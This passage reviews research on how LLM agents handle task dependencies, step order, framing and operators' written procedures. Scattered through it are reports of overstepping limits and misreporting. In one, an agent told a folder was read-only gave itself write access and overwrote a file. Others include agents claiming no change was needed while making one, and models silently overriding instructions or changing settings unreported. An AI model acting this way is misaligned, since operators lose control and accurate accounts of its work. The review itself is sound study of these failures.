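In *PeakBench*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing dependencies directly. They generated 300 tasks that require several software tools, ran the tool calls in an isolated environment and then changed their order. If a call failed because it lacked an input, it depended on an earlier call. In a manual check of about 100 tasks, 94% of the resulting dependency graphs matched the one human annotators considered best. However, the method can't detect a stipulated order, because breaking one doesn't make a tool fail.

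Eight models then had to work out the dependencies from the task and the tool descriptions. Their F1 scores for arrows ranged from 0.839 for GPT-5 to 0.663 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's graphs were on average 0.42 edits away from the correct ones. If each edit counts as one, at least 58% of its graphs must have been correct.

A model that turned each list of steps into a chain would probably have scored lower than this, at least if the tasks contain as much independent work as the researchers intended. But the F1 scores combine spurious and missed dependencies, and the researchers did not vary the wording of the tasks, so the remaining errors could have many causes besides narrated order.

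### Calling tools one at a time

A model may recognise that two steps are independent and still do them in sequence. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 178 tasks with simulated tools. The correct solution was to make two independent calls at the same time in 40 of the tasks, and two calls in sequence in another 40.

Under one score, a task counted as finished if the agent made the right calls in any order. The efficiency score also required the agent to run the right calls together and the right ones in sequence. The table gives both scores as percentages for everyday tasks, averaged over four runs.

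| Model | Parallel tasks: finished | Parallel tasks: efficient | Serial tasks: finished | Serial tasks: efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.75 | 0 | 77.50 | 77.50 |
| o3 | 85.00 | 0 | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| o4-mini | 70.00 | 0 | 72.50 | 72.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.75 | 22.50 | 58.75 | 58.75 |
| GLM-4.6 | 77.50 | 76.25 | 92.50 | 75.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.75 | 93.75 | 86.25 | 51.25 |

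GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini also scored zero for efficiency on the parallel tasks from professional settings. Across both settings, GPT-5 finished 104 of its 160 runs on parallel tasks without ever making the two calls together. A model that misread dependencies would probably still get some of these simple pairs right. An exact zero for three models from the same company suggests a shared cause, such as similar training or the way the test software connected to OpenAI's models.

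Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite error and sent the two calls together in about 40% of the everyday serial runs it finished. This should have been impossible if the second call needed information from the first. The scoring checked only the names of some tools, which may explain part of the result. But some tasks may have counted as serial only because the request mentioned the steps in a certain order, in which case Claude was right to ignore that order unless the operator required it.

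*TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences between models on 200 open-ended tasks, such as checking holiday dates, suggesting a destination and planning the trip. The prompt told the models to analyse dependencies and allowed parallel calls. On the harder tasks, GLM-4.5 averaged 35 rounds of tool calls and completed 64.7% of the work. DeepSeek-R1 completed 62.0% in six rounds, so most of GLM-4.5's rounds were probably unnecessary. QwQ-32B usually made all its calls in one round, even when some depended on the results of others, and completed only 29.4%.

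### When parallel work goes wrong

An agent can do worse by starting too many steps at once than by working in sequence. In *Haste Makes Waste* (2025), a model must cook several dishes as quickly as possible and work out from the recipes which actions can overlap. Some actions must follow others within a set time. A plan that fills every idle moment can exceed one of these time limits and ruin the dish.

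The same could happen in the server move. Suppose the copy and the switch run unattended, one employee writes the notice and refreshes the help page, and the notice must go out within ten minutes of the switch. If the employee starts on the help page at minute 60, while the switch is running, the notice has to wait until minute 100, although the switch ends at minute 70. Starting the help page at minute 0 would avoid the conflict. The help page is still independent of the other steps, but the employee's availability and the notice's deadline restrict when it can start.

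Counting the steps that run at once does not show how much time an agent saves. In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), ten models divided tasks among other agents. Kimi-k2.5 kept the most agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. *SwarmBench* measures the saving by dividing the total time spent on all model and tool calls by the task's actual duration. This measure can also mislead, because two agents doing the same work at once would raise it without finishing the task any sooner. Comparing the actual duration with the critical path would avoid this problem.

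### Other reasons for working in sequence

Serial behaviour therefore does not prove that an agent has misread the dependencies. The agent may be cautious, since parallel calls can overload a computer or fail in ways that are hard to diagnose. The best evidence for this comes from the second part of the PeakBench study, in which Chen and colleagues gave the models the correct dependency graph and asked them to set a start time for each call. Starting every call as soon as its inputs were ready took an average of 8.62 seconds, compared with 15.19 seconds for running the calls one at a time. The table gives each model's F1 score for recovering the graph and the length of its schedules in seconds, first with the graph alone and then with data on each call's duration and computing resource use.

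| Model | F1 for arrows | Correct graph only | Graph and resource data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.839 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.807 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5 | 0.772 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 0.771 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.764 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.733 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.688 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.663 | 13.1 | 8.8 |

GPT-5 was the best at recovering the dependency graph but produced the slowest schedules when it had only the graph. Because it already had the correct dependencies, misreading them cannot explain the delay. Some of the delay may come from not knowing how long each call would take, since a model that must set start times in advance may allow extra time. But Chen and colleagues report that data on processor and memory use accounted for most of the improvement, which supports the explanation that the model was being cautious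 about overloading the computer.

Working in sequence can also help. When Xu and colleagues made GLM-4.5 call tools strictly in sequence, it completed 71.8% of the work, up from 63.1%. They suggest that the extra rounds gave it more chances to judge which subtasks depended on others. If so, working in sequence may be a good choice for an agent that is unsure about dependencies, as distinct from one that wrongly believes a dependency exists.

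*ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that models can schedule parallel work when they know the dependencies. In its simulated kitchen, GPT-5 completed 65% of the orders, while people completed every order in the subset they tried. But when Zhang and colleagues removed the kitchen and supplied the subtasks, durations and dependencies, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 solved every problem. Their plans took 1% to 7% longer than the best possible ones according to the paper's text, or 2% to 9% according to its table. The kitchen also required the models to move around and share equipment, so their lower success there does not show that they misread the recipes.

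Training may also teach a model to wait for each call's result before making the next. The zeros in the MCPAgentBench results are consistent with such a habit, though there is no direct evidence of how OpenAI trained these models. Xu and colleagues showed that training can at least change an agent's scheduling. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 tasks and rewarded it for completing the work and for making calls in parallel. Its average time fell from 42.0 to 36.1 seconds, and its completion rate rose from 26.8% to 33.1%. However, the trained model also chose better tools and wrote less than half as much text, so parallel calls may account for only part of the time saved.

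The software around a model can impose a sequence too. If it accepts only one call per turn, the agent has to work serially even when the model knows the steps are independent. Comparing models in the same software helps, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) does this by giving every model the same 27 tools and disabling the program's built-in ones. But even then, a limit could affect all the models, or a setting could affect only one company's models. Liu and colleagues also used the same test software for every model, and OpenAI's models still behaved differently from the rest.

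Finally, an agent may have no incentive to work quickly. If developers select and train models mainly on tests that score correct results, working in sequence carries no penalty and avoids some errors. An instruction that doesn't mention speed gives the agent no reason to run steps in parallel instead.

### Separating the explanations

The server move could help separate these explanations. Researchers would tell an agent to "copy the data, switch traffic, notify customers and refresh the help page" in one version, and to "refresh the help page, copy the data, switch traffic and notify customers" in the other. Only the position of the help page changes between versions, while the dependencies stay the same. The agent would need software that lets it start one job while another is running.

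If the agent does the help page last in the first version and first in the second, narrated order is influencing its plan. But the makespan would be 115 minutes both times, whether the agent believes the steps depend on each other or works down the list out of habit. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by making the help page unavailable in the second version. An agent that thinks the copy depends on the help page will wait, while one following habit can move on to the copy.

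They could then repeat the task with one change at a time and see which change brings the makespan down to 75 minutes.

| Explanation | If the help page is unavailable | Change that should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Misread dependency | Waits | Supply the correct dependency graph |
| Caution | Starts the copy | State that the system can handle both jobs at once |
| Training on single calls | Starts the copy | Train the model on parallel calls |
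| Software limit | Starts the copy | Use software that accepts parallel calls |
| No reason to hurry | Starts the copy | State that finishing early matters |

The predictions are less clear in practice because more than one explanation can apply to the same agent. An agent might also stop whenever any step fails. The researchers could check for this by including a task whose steps are plainly unrelated, such as booking a meeting room and renaming a file. An agent that also stops when one of these steps fails is reacting to the failure rather than to a supposed dependency.

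A waiting agent may also have understood the dependencies but taken the order in which the sentence lists the steps as an instruction. To check this, the researchers would need to repeat the test with a line saying that any order that works is acceptable. If the agent then moves on to the copy, it probably took the original order as an instruction, although the extra line might also have prompted it to reconsider which steps depend on each other. Asking the agent to draw the dependency graph before it starts, in a separate set of runs, would help distinguish these two explanations.

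## Framing effects: when wording changes the plan but not the task

An agent's plan should depend on the task, not on how the operator describes it. If two descriptions have the same goal and dependency graph but lead a model to different plans, the difference is a framing effect. The term comes from psychology, where Tversky and Kahneman used it in 1981 for choices that change when the same options are worded differently.

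Narrated order is one of several things an operator can change without changing the task. In the server move, for example, the operator could change:

- the order, by mentioning the help page first instead of last
- the phrasing, by writing "the switch has to wait for the copy" instead of "copy the data, then switch traffic"
- the names, by calling the new server "Aurora"
- the stated purpose, by adding that the move is meant to reassure customers
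- the prominent details, by adding that the switch takes only ten minutes, which might tempt a model to do it first

A model can write different plans from identical text, so a change of plan after rewording is not always a framing effect. A different plan is also not always worse, since the server move has four valid orders. The evidence on framing comes from models that write schedules, direct a simulated robot, or answer questions.

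### Scheduling problems in different words

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, tested narrated order separately from other wording changes. They used templates to turn 1,132 standard scheduling problems into text, such as assigning nurses to shifts and planning projects whose activities depend on each other. They asked thirteen models to write complete schedules, and a program checked whether each schedule was feasible, meaning that it broke none of the problem's mandatory rules.

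For 470 of the problems, the researchers compared a plain version with versions that changed the order of the constraints, the names and setting, the phrasing, or all three. Average feasibility fell from 26.1% for the plain version to 21.5% when all three changed. The paper's lower figure of 15.2% covers all 1,132 problems. Project-scheduling problems, which most models usually failed, make up 62% of the full set but only 43% of the 470, so comparing 26.1% with 15.2% would exaggerate the effect of wording.

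The table shows the percentage of feasible schedules for the 470 problems.

| Type of problem | Number | All models, plain | All models, all changes | GPT-5.5, plain | GPT-5.5, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects, one way to do each activity | 100 | 12.3 | 3.8 | 82.0 | 20.0 |
| Projects, several ways to do each activity | 100 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| Jobs with fixed steps on shared machines | 100 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
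| Nurse rosters, first collection | 69 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| Nurse rosters, second collection | 80 | 33.8 | 29.2 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| University timetables | 21 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Most of the drop came from project scheduling. The templates for these problems state each dependency in a sentence, some mentioning the earlier activity first ("must completely finish before") and others the later one ("is restricted from starting until"). The machine problems, where feasibility did not fall, always list the steps of a job in the order they must happen. One would expect this pattern if models had trouble with dependencies narrated backwards. But Sharma and Sharma do not report results for each template, and the two types of problem differ in many other ways.

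For the version that changed only the order of the constraints, the measure was the number of rules a schedule broke per scheduled item. Going from the plain order to a shuffled one changed this number clearly more than going from one shuffle to another for five of the 13 models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4. Some schedules improved and others got worse, so reordering altered the plans without consistently harming them. Changing the original setting or phrasing mostly had no more effect than swapping one alternative setting or set of phrases for another.

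This comparison probably understates the effect of order. The researchers used settings meant to make a model give the same output for the same text, so a difference between two shuffles is itself mostly an effect of order. The number of rules Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke per item typically changed by 0.064 between shuffles and by 0.053 between the plain order and a shuffle. The model showed no clear sensitivity to order on the researchers' test, although its schedules evidently changed with every reordering.

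However, changing only the order left the rate of broken rules unchanged on at least three quarters of the problems for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test. Its large drop in project scheduling must therefore come from the other changes, from their combination with order, or from the remaining problems.

The text states every dependency explicitly, as did the shuffled logical rules discussed earlier. The test shows that narrated order can change a schedule, but it does not show that the models mistook narrated order for dependency.

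### Misleading suggestions and purposes

A description can also suggest a wrong answer. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, built 54,756 questions from 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and household robotics. In one legal case, someone wants to know whom to name in a small-claims suit against a chain store. One framing suggests the correct category ("Is this a courts question?") and another suggests a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"). The suggestion can appear in the question, in a reason attached to it (such as the person's dissatisfaction with the store), or in both.

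Nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered 55% to 62% of neutrally worded multiple-choice questions correctly. They scored 70% to 90% when the wording favoured the right answer and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. A misleading reason lowered accuracy only slightly if the question did not name a wrong answer. But the published templates for those questions name the right answer, which may have offset the misleading reason.

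Models answered every version of a case correctly for between 1.4% and 35.2% of cases with multiple-choice questions, and for none with yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no test is very strict, since each case had more than 54 versions. Some of the answers are also debatable. The study's definition of a consumer issue includes small claims about the quality of service, so a model could reasonably call the chain-store case both a courts question and a consumer question. Within each model family, larger models were generally more consistent when the wording was misleading, so the results don't support inverse scaling.

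In the robotics part, which comes closer to planning, GPT-4.1 mini directed a simulated robot through 162 household tasks. One neutral instruction was to put a candle, a candle holder and a plant container on the living-room table. The helpful versions added that this was for decoration, and the misleading versions added that it was for clearing the table. The results table gives the average percentage of each task that the robot completed.

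| Constraint in the task | Neutral | Helpful purpose | Misleading purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 62 | 63 |
| Spatial | 66 | 66 | 59 |
| Temporal | 39 | 38 | 33 |

A misleading purpose lowered completion only in tasks with spatial or temporal constraints. The model also revised its plan about 10 times per task instead of 8.9. Chance may account for some of the difference, since the published percentages imply 54 tasks of each type and the paper gives no margins of error for these averages.

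The task probably changed, too. In the most explicit misleading version, the robot is told that putting the objects on the table is "inappropriate" for clearing it, and is then told to put them there. A person given this instruction might well ask what it meant. The example changes the purpose of the task rather than the order of its steps, so the lower score on temporal tasks is not evidence that narrated order misled the model.

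### Agent and exam framings

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) found no consistent effect from changing the role a prompt gave the model. The model received about 30 problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, with a limit on the total text it could use to solve them. It had to choose which problems to attempt and in what order. A plan scored 0 if it was no better than a random order and 1 if it was the best possible.

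The researchers compared a neutral prompt with one that addressed the model as an autonomous planning agent and one that described a timed exam. They tested Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 27B, each with and without extended reasoning, at three spending limits. When only the overall limit was binding, the best and worst prompts differed by 0.02 to 0.19. The agent prompt did best in five of the 12 comparisons, the exam prompt in four and the neutral prompt in three.

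Al Nazi and Roy Dipta say that this small test does not establish whether framing has a general effect. The test compared only one plan per condition, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the differences. The agent and exam prompts also differed from the neutral prompt in more than the role, because they warned that some problems might be too difficult. None of the problems depended on another, so the test does not show whether framing affects how models interpret dependencies.

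### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four leading models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, and the models missed that dependency. Narrated order plays no obvious part in the mistake. The short distance suggests walking, and the requirement that rules it out is unstated.

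*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published by the AI company Opper, found that only 11 models answered correctly on the first attempt. Five were right in all ten repetitions, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten.

Showing a framing effect requires at least two descriptions of the same task. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a task with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Changing the distance changes a fact as well as the wording, but the dependency and the correct answer stay the same. The researchers also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where the best choice does depend on distance.

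All six models tested switched from walking to driving as the distance grew, somewhere between 800 metres and 3 kilometres, and did so in much the same way whether the trip was for coffee or a car wash. Replacing the distance in the question changed their preference 8.7 to 38 times as much as replacing the goal.

These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they had no chance to reason first. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to "walk" and "drive" as its immediate answer.

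Li and colleagues wrote 500 questions to test whether the problem goes beyond car washes. Most of the questions set an obvious cue against an unstated requirement. For example, a nearby destination suggests walking, but a person can't carry a sofa there on foot. They asked 14 models each question ten times. Each model got between 70% and 86% of its individual answers right, but even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 74.6% of the questions correctly all ten times. Questions that required an object to be at the destination were the hardest.

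The models often had the necessary knowledge. They averaged 74.5% on questions with a small hint, such as emphasis on the words "my car", and 59.2% on questions without one.

But some correct answers came from excessive caution. When the researchers removed the requirement, for example by changing the goal to picking up a car wash gift card, 12 of the 14 models did worse, and the average fell from 69.2% to 50.9%. A model that recommends taking the car to collect a gift card has added a spurious dependency, so a test with only the original question would overstate its ability.

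Newer models give mixed answers to the car wash question. In later Opper polls, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both said to drive and explained that the car had to be there. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 chose driving. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls the mistake salience bias and gives examples from Gemini and DeepSeek. One answer per model is weak evidence of reliability. The question has been widely discussed online, so newer models may have learned the answer during training. A correct reply therefore does not show that they would notice an unstated requirement in an unfamiliar task.

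The instructions given with the question also affect accuracy. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several sets of instructions. Without instructions, the model was never right. It was right 30% of the time when the prompt described a role and gave details such as the car's model and where it was parked. It was right 85% of the time when the prompt described the same role and told it to work through the situation, task, action and result.

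In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the role and the four-part instruction, and the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then tested the four-part instruction inside more than 60 lines of standing instructions from a commercial interview-coaching program. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

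Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for encouraging the model to answer before it reasoned. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly identified the requirement. Jo's explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment did not remove those instructions one at a time. The long prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate, which may have affected how it treated a question about a car. Still, the question was the same each time, so an operator's standing instructions can change a model's answer even when they are unrelated to the task.

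## Operators' instructions and the cost of reading their order literally

Operators often give an agent a procedure, such as the steps for moving a website or releasing a new version of a program. The argument that agents read these procedures too literally runs as follows:

1. Operators write the steps in an order that is convenient for them.
2. Agents treat the written order as binding.
3. Operators did not mean some of these orders to bind.
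4. Agents therefore waste time or act wrongly while appearing obedient.

In the server move, an agent that leaves the help page until last because the operator mentioned it last takes 115 minutes instead of 75. The operator may never notice the delay, because every step succeeds and the record of the work matches the request.

Some of the evidence on this argument comes from agents carrying out tasks, so it is more direct than most of the evidence on wording. But only one of the agent studies below reordered the steps in the agent's instructions, and its results count against the claim that agents treat written order as binding.

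### Convenient orders and binding ones

No study appears to have asked operators when they meant the order of steps in their instructions to be binding, so the claims about operators rest on indirect evidence. Writers have to mention one step before another whether or not the order matters. Even the annotators who drew dependency graphs for TaskLAMA sometimes produced plain sequences at first.

The instruction files that programming agents read at the start of each session offer a closer parallel. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, point out that these files mix rules with descriptions, and both can be phrased as commands. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule about order. "Use print() for progress messages" may only describe how the program worked when someone wrote the line, and people seldom check whether it still holds. Xu and Wu cite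 a survey of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed since their first version.

An order can go out of date in the same way. If the help page was once part of the main website, it made sense to refresh it after the move. Once the company puts the page on a separate site, the refresh no longer depends on the move, but the file may still list it last.

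An agent cannot solve this problem by ignoring written order, because an order the operator requires, such as approval before release, can look exactly like one that is merely convenient or out of date.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, describes a similar case. A user told a programming agent that a folder was read-only and instructed it only to propose a change to a file there. The agent agreed, then gave itself permission to write to the file and overwrote it. The restriction still applied even though the agent was able to bypass it.

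### Whether agents keep to a given order

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model fix reported bugs in real software. Its standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

- Navigate: find the code that matters.
- Reproduce: write a test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch: change the code.
- Validate: test the change.

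The researchers ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations. To measure order compliance, they noted when the agent first entered each phase. They then took the largest set of phases that it entered in the planned order and divided its size by the number of phases in the plan. In one run, the agent began reproducing at action 1, navigating at action 5, patching at action 8 and validating at action 10. Three of the four phases followed the planned order, so the run scored 0.75. Skipping a phase also lowers the score.

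The measure does not show whether a departure from the plan did any harm. Suppose an operator lists the server steps as copy, switch, notify, refresh. An agent that refreshes the help page first saves time, while one that switches traffic before copying the data sends visitors to an empty server, yet both score 0.75.

The most relevant variation used a plan that put patching before reproducing the bug. The table compares it with a variation that kept the standard order and repeated the plan every five steps. The table covers only runs that fixed the bug. "Phases" is the share of planned phases that appeared at all, and "order" is order compliance.

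| Model | Standard order, phases | Standard order, order | New order, phases | New order, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Devstral-small's compliance score is almost perfect under the standard plan but drops to 0.75 when the order changes. An agent would get that score by carrying out all four phases in the old order, and the researchers confirm that Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug before patching it. Most of its runs also followed the standard order when it had no plan, so its high score under the standard plan is little evidence that the written order guided it.

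The other three scores are harder to interpret. The researchers labelled a new test as reproduction if the agent wrote it before changing the code, and as validation if afterwards. Unless they adjusted the labels for this variation, an agent that obeyed the new order exactly would get no credit for reproducing and could not score above 0.75 either.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues conclude that agents replace a poor order with one that works better. Habit would produce the same behaviour, although Devstral-small's habit was sensible, since a test that demonstrates a bug is most useful before the bug is fixed. Repeating the plan every five steps raised all four models' success rates, so agents sometimes depart from a plan because they lose track of it.

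Agents also depart from plans they wrote themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act one step at a time. The models completed every checkable step in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. (The abstract gives 22% to 45% for three of the four benchmarks, but the lowest figure in the results table is 12.1%.) In simulated household tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed 36.5% of its plans with four or five steps and 1.2% of those with eight to ten. As in the bug-fixing study, a missing step counts as a failure, so these figures reflect omitted steps as well as changes in order.

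The claim that agents treat the written order as binding is therefore too strong as a generalization. But the models in the bug-fixing study are well behind the best models of late 2026, and a newer model that follows instructions more closely might also follow their order more closely.

### Recipes in which order matters

Operators also need agents to keep an order when it affects the result. In *CDR-Bench* (2026), models clean up texts by following a recipe of operations such as removing web addresses, redacting personal details and rejecting texts that are too short. Each operation changes the text that the next one receives, so a text may be long enough to pass a length check before redaction but too short afterwards. The models receive the recipe in words and must produce the final text directly, without tools, so the benchmark tests models rather than agents.

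Each group contained recipes with the same operations in different orders, and a model solved a group only if it got every order right. With ordinary prompts, no model solved more than 4.9% of the groups with rearranged edits. The best result was 18.7%, for groups with a check moved to the beginning, middle or end.

Much of this failure is unrelated to order. GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 30.3% of single edits, 22.7% of recipes whose order did not matter and 14.0% of recipes with rearranged edits. A model that solves 14% of individual recipes would solve about 2% of pairs if its successes were independent, so solving 4.9% does not show that getting both orders right is an extra difficulty. The drop from 22.7% to 14.0% is better evidence that order makes the task harder.

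When the researchers swapped operations, 59.4% of three models' wrong outputs were closer to the result of the original order and 38.6% to the result of the order in the instructions. A model that took the narrated order literally should have shown the opposite pattern. The difference was large only for Gemma 4, at 68.0% against 29.8%. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-35B, it was about 55% against 43% for each.

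The models ran with extended reasoning switched off where possible. Switching it on raised success by up to 19.6 points on recipes that moved a check, but helped less on recipes that rearranged edits.

### Acting from routine

An agent can act in the written order even when it makes little use of the instructions, because the situation often suggests the next step. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, interrupted simulated tasks partway through and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models could still see their earlier actions and the current situation, and the prompt allowed them to ask for clarification.

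GPT-5.6-Sol kept acting in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in a simulated online shop. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a next step, such as when it had picked up an object and reached a place to put it, and 28.9% of the time when a choice remained open. Continuing can be reasonable if the earlier actions hint at the goal, although they don't establish what the user wants.

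The researchers then fine-tuned seven smaller models on recorded runs. During training, the models' attention to the task description generally fell and their attention to the current situation rose. Attention here is the weight a model's internal calculation gives to each part of the text, so it only indirectly shows what the model relies on.

A second test, which gives stronger evidence, left the situation unchanged but replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, models repeated the recorded action more often at later stages of training. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Penalizing Qwen3-8B during training for ignoring such changes of task raised its average success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%.

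These experiments changed the goal, not the order of steps. But if an operator adds an approval step to a familiar release procedure, a model trained on the original version might skip it for the same reason.

### Obeying an instruction that no longer applies

Agents can also follow written instructions too faithfully. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code consistently used another. They asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each project. Without further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code.

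Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex also changed working code to fit the file, and in 17 of those, the project's original tests no longer passed.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The agent's software presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. To test this explanation, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the code when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and all the tests passed.

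However, following the file was not clearly a mistake. A team changing a convention may update the file before the code, so when the file disagrees with all the existing code, either could be out of date. When Claude Code cannot tell which one is, its usual response of following the instruction and reporting the conflict is defensible. The added sentence would make an agent ignore a new rule as readily as an old one, and the experiment covered only outdated files.

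An agent can also obey an instruction without achieving its purpose. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes an agent that ran the test command in the instruction file, but the folder named in the command no longer existed, so no tests ran. An operator who checked only whether the agent had followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong.

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, studied agents that kept following instructions after the work was done. A simulated user asked Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor a program, which means tidying its code without changing what it does. The 60 programs were already clean, and most of the measurable improvement came in the first round. Across five models and 3,000 turns, the agents left the code unchanged only 454 times. On the 50 shorter programs, GPT-5.4 changed on average about 31 times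 as many lines as the original program contained. Asking for more reasoning did not solve the problem in a smaller test with GPT-5.5.

The user kept asking for changes, so an agent that kept making them was following instructions. More troubling, agents sometimes said no change was needed and made one anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 71.7% of the turns in which it said one of the ten larger programs needed no change.

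That rate may be too high, because the researchers identified the statements with a keyword search. Their figures imply that the search flagged about 597 turns across all models, and that about 167 of these contained edits. They count these 167 as false alarms when reporting the search's accuracy, but as contradictions when reporting the agents' behaviour. In some of them, the agent may have declined one change and made another.

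The refactoring study and the instruction-file study make it plausible that an agent would also keep following an outdated order, but neither shows this, because neither changed the order of any steps.

### Changing instructions without saying so

Some models have the opposite fault and override clear instructions. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a staff policy. A model could suggest changes as long as it kept them separate from the main draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when the model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. The rate was 42.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 29.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.8% for the other 13 models combined.

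The two Claude models differed most from the rest in law, human resources, healthcare and finance. This suggests the models were reacting to the content of the requests, so the result does not show that they would skip an approval step in an ordinary software release.

When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, the model admitted to substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of cases. These admissions add little to the evidence because, as Breunig (2026) observes in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision.

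An explicit instruction does not always prevent a model from making undisclosed changes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o was instructed to report a document's claim without checking or correcting it, but still reversed the claim in its summary.

An agent can also read an instruction too literally and make unreported changes in the same action. Breunig describes experiments in which an offhand remark, or a question meant for later, led Claude to change many settings on the next run without mentioning it. Breunig had similar problems with GPT and GLM models, and largely solved them with standing instructions to change one thing at a time.

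How closely a model obeys also depends on its version. About 58% of the models in *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) complied fully in a test where instructions conflicted with the model's payoff. On one of the test's two measures of compliance, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.05 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.00. Operators therefore cannot assume that a new version will treat a written order the same way as the previous one.

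### When to reorder, wait or ask

An agent that sees a quicker order can use it, keep to the given one, or ask. Suppose the operator in charge of the server move writes "copy the data, switch traffic, notify customers and refresh the help page". Refreshing the help page during the copy would save 40 minutes. But the company may require a manager to approve the notice when it goes out, and may forbid anyone to change the help page before then.

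Let p be the chance that such a rule exists, s the time saved if it does not, and L the net loss from breaking it, measured in equivalent minutes of work. Reordering without asking is worthwhile on average only if (1 − p) × s > p × L, or p < s / (s + L). If s is 40 minutes and L is 2,000 minutes (about 33 hours), the threshold is 40 / 2,040, or just under 2%. If L is only 100 minutes, the threshold rises to about 29%. An agent that can do only one thing at a time saves nothing by reordering, so it should keep to the given order.

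Asking also takes the operator's time and may delay the work. If the answer is reliable, asking is better than reordering when this lost time is less than p × L, and better than keeping the given order when it is less than (1 − p) × s. The table shows the best choice for different values of p, the chance of a rule, when the loss L is 2,000 minutes.

| Cost of asking | Reorder without asking | Ask | Keep the given order |
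|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 95% | Above 95% |
| 10 minutes | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 75% | Above 75% |
| 30 minutes | Below 1.5% | 1.5% to 25% | Above 25% |
| 40 minutes or more | Below 2% | Never | Above 2% |

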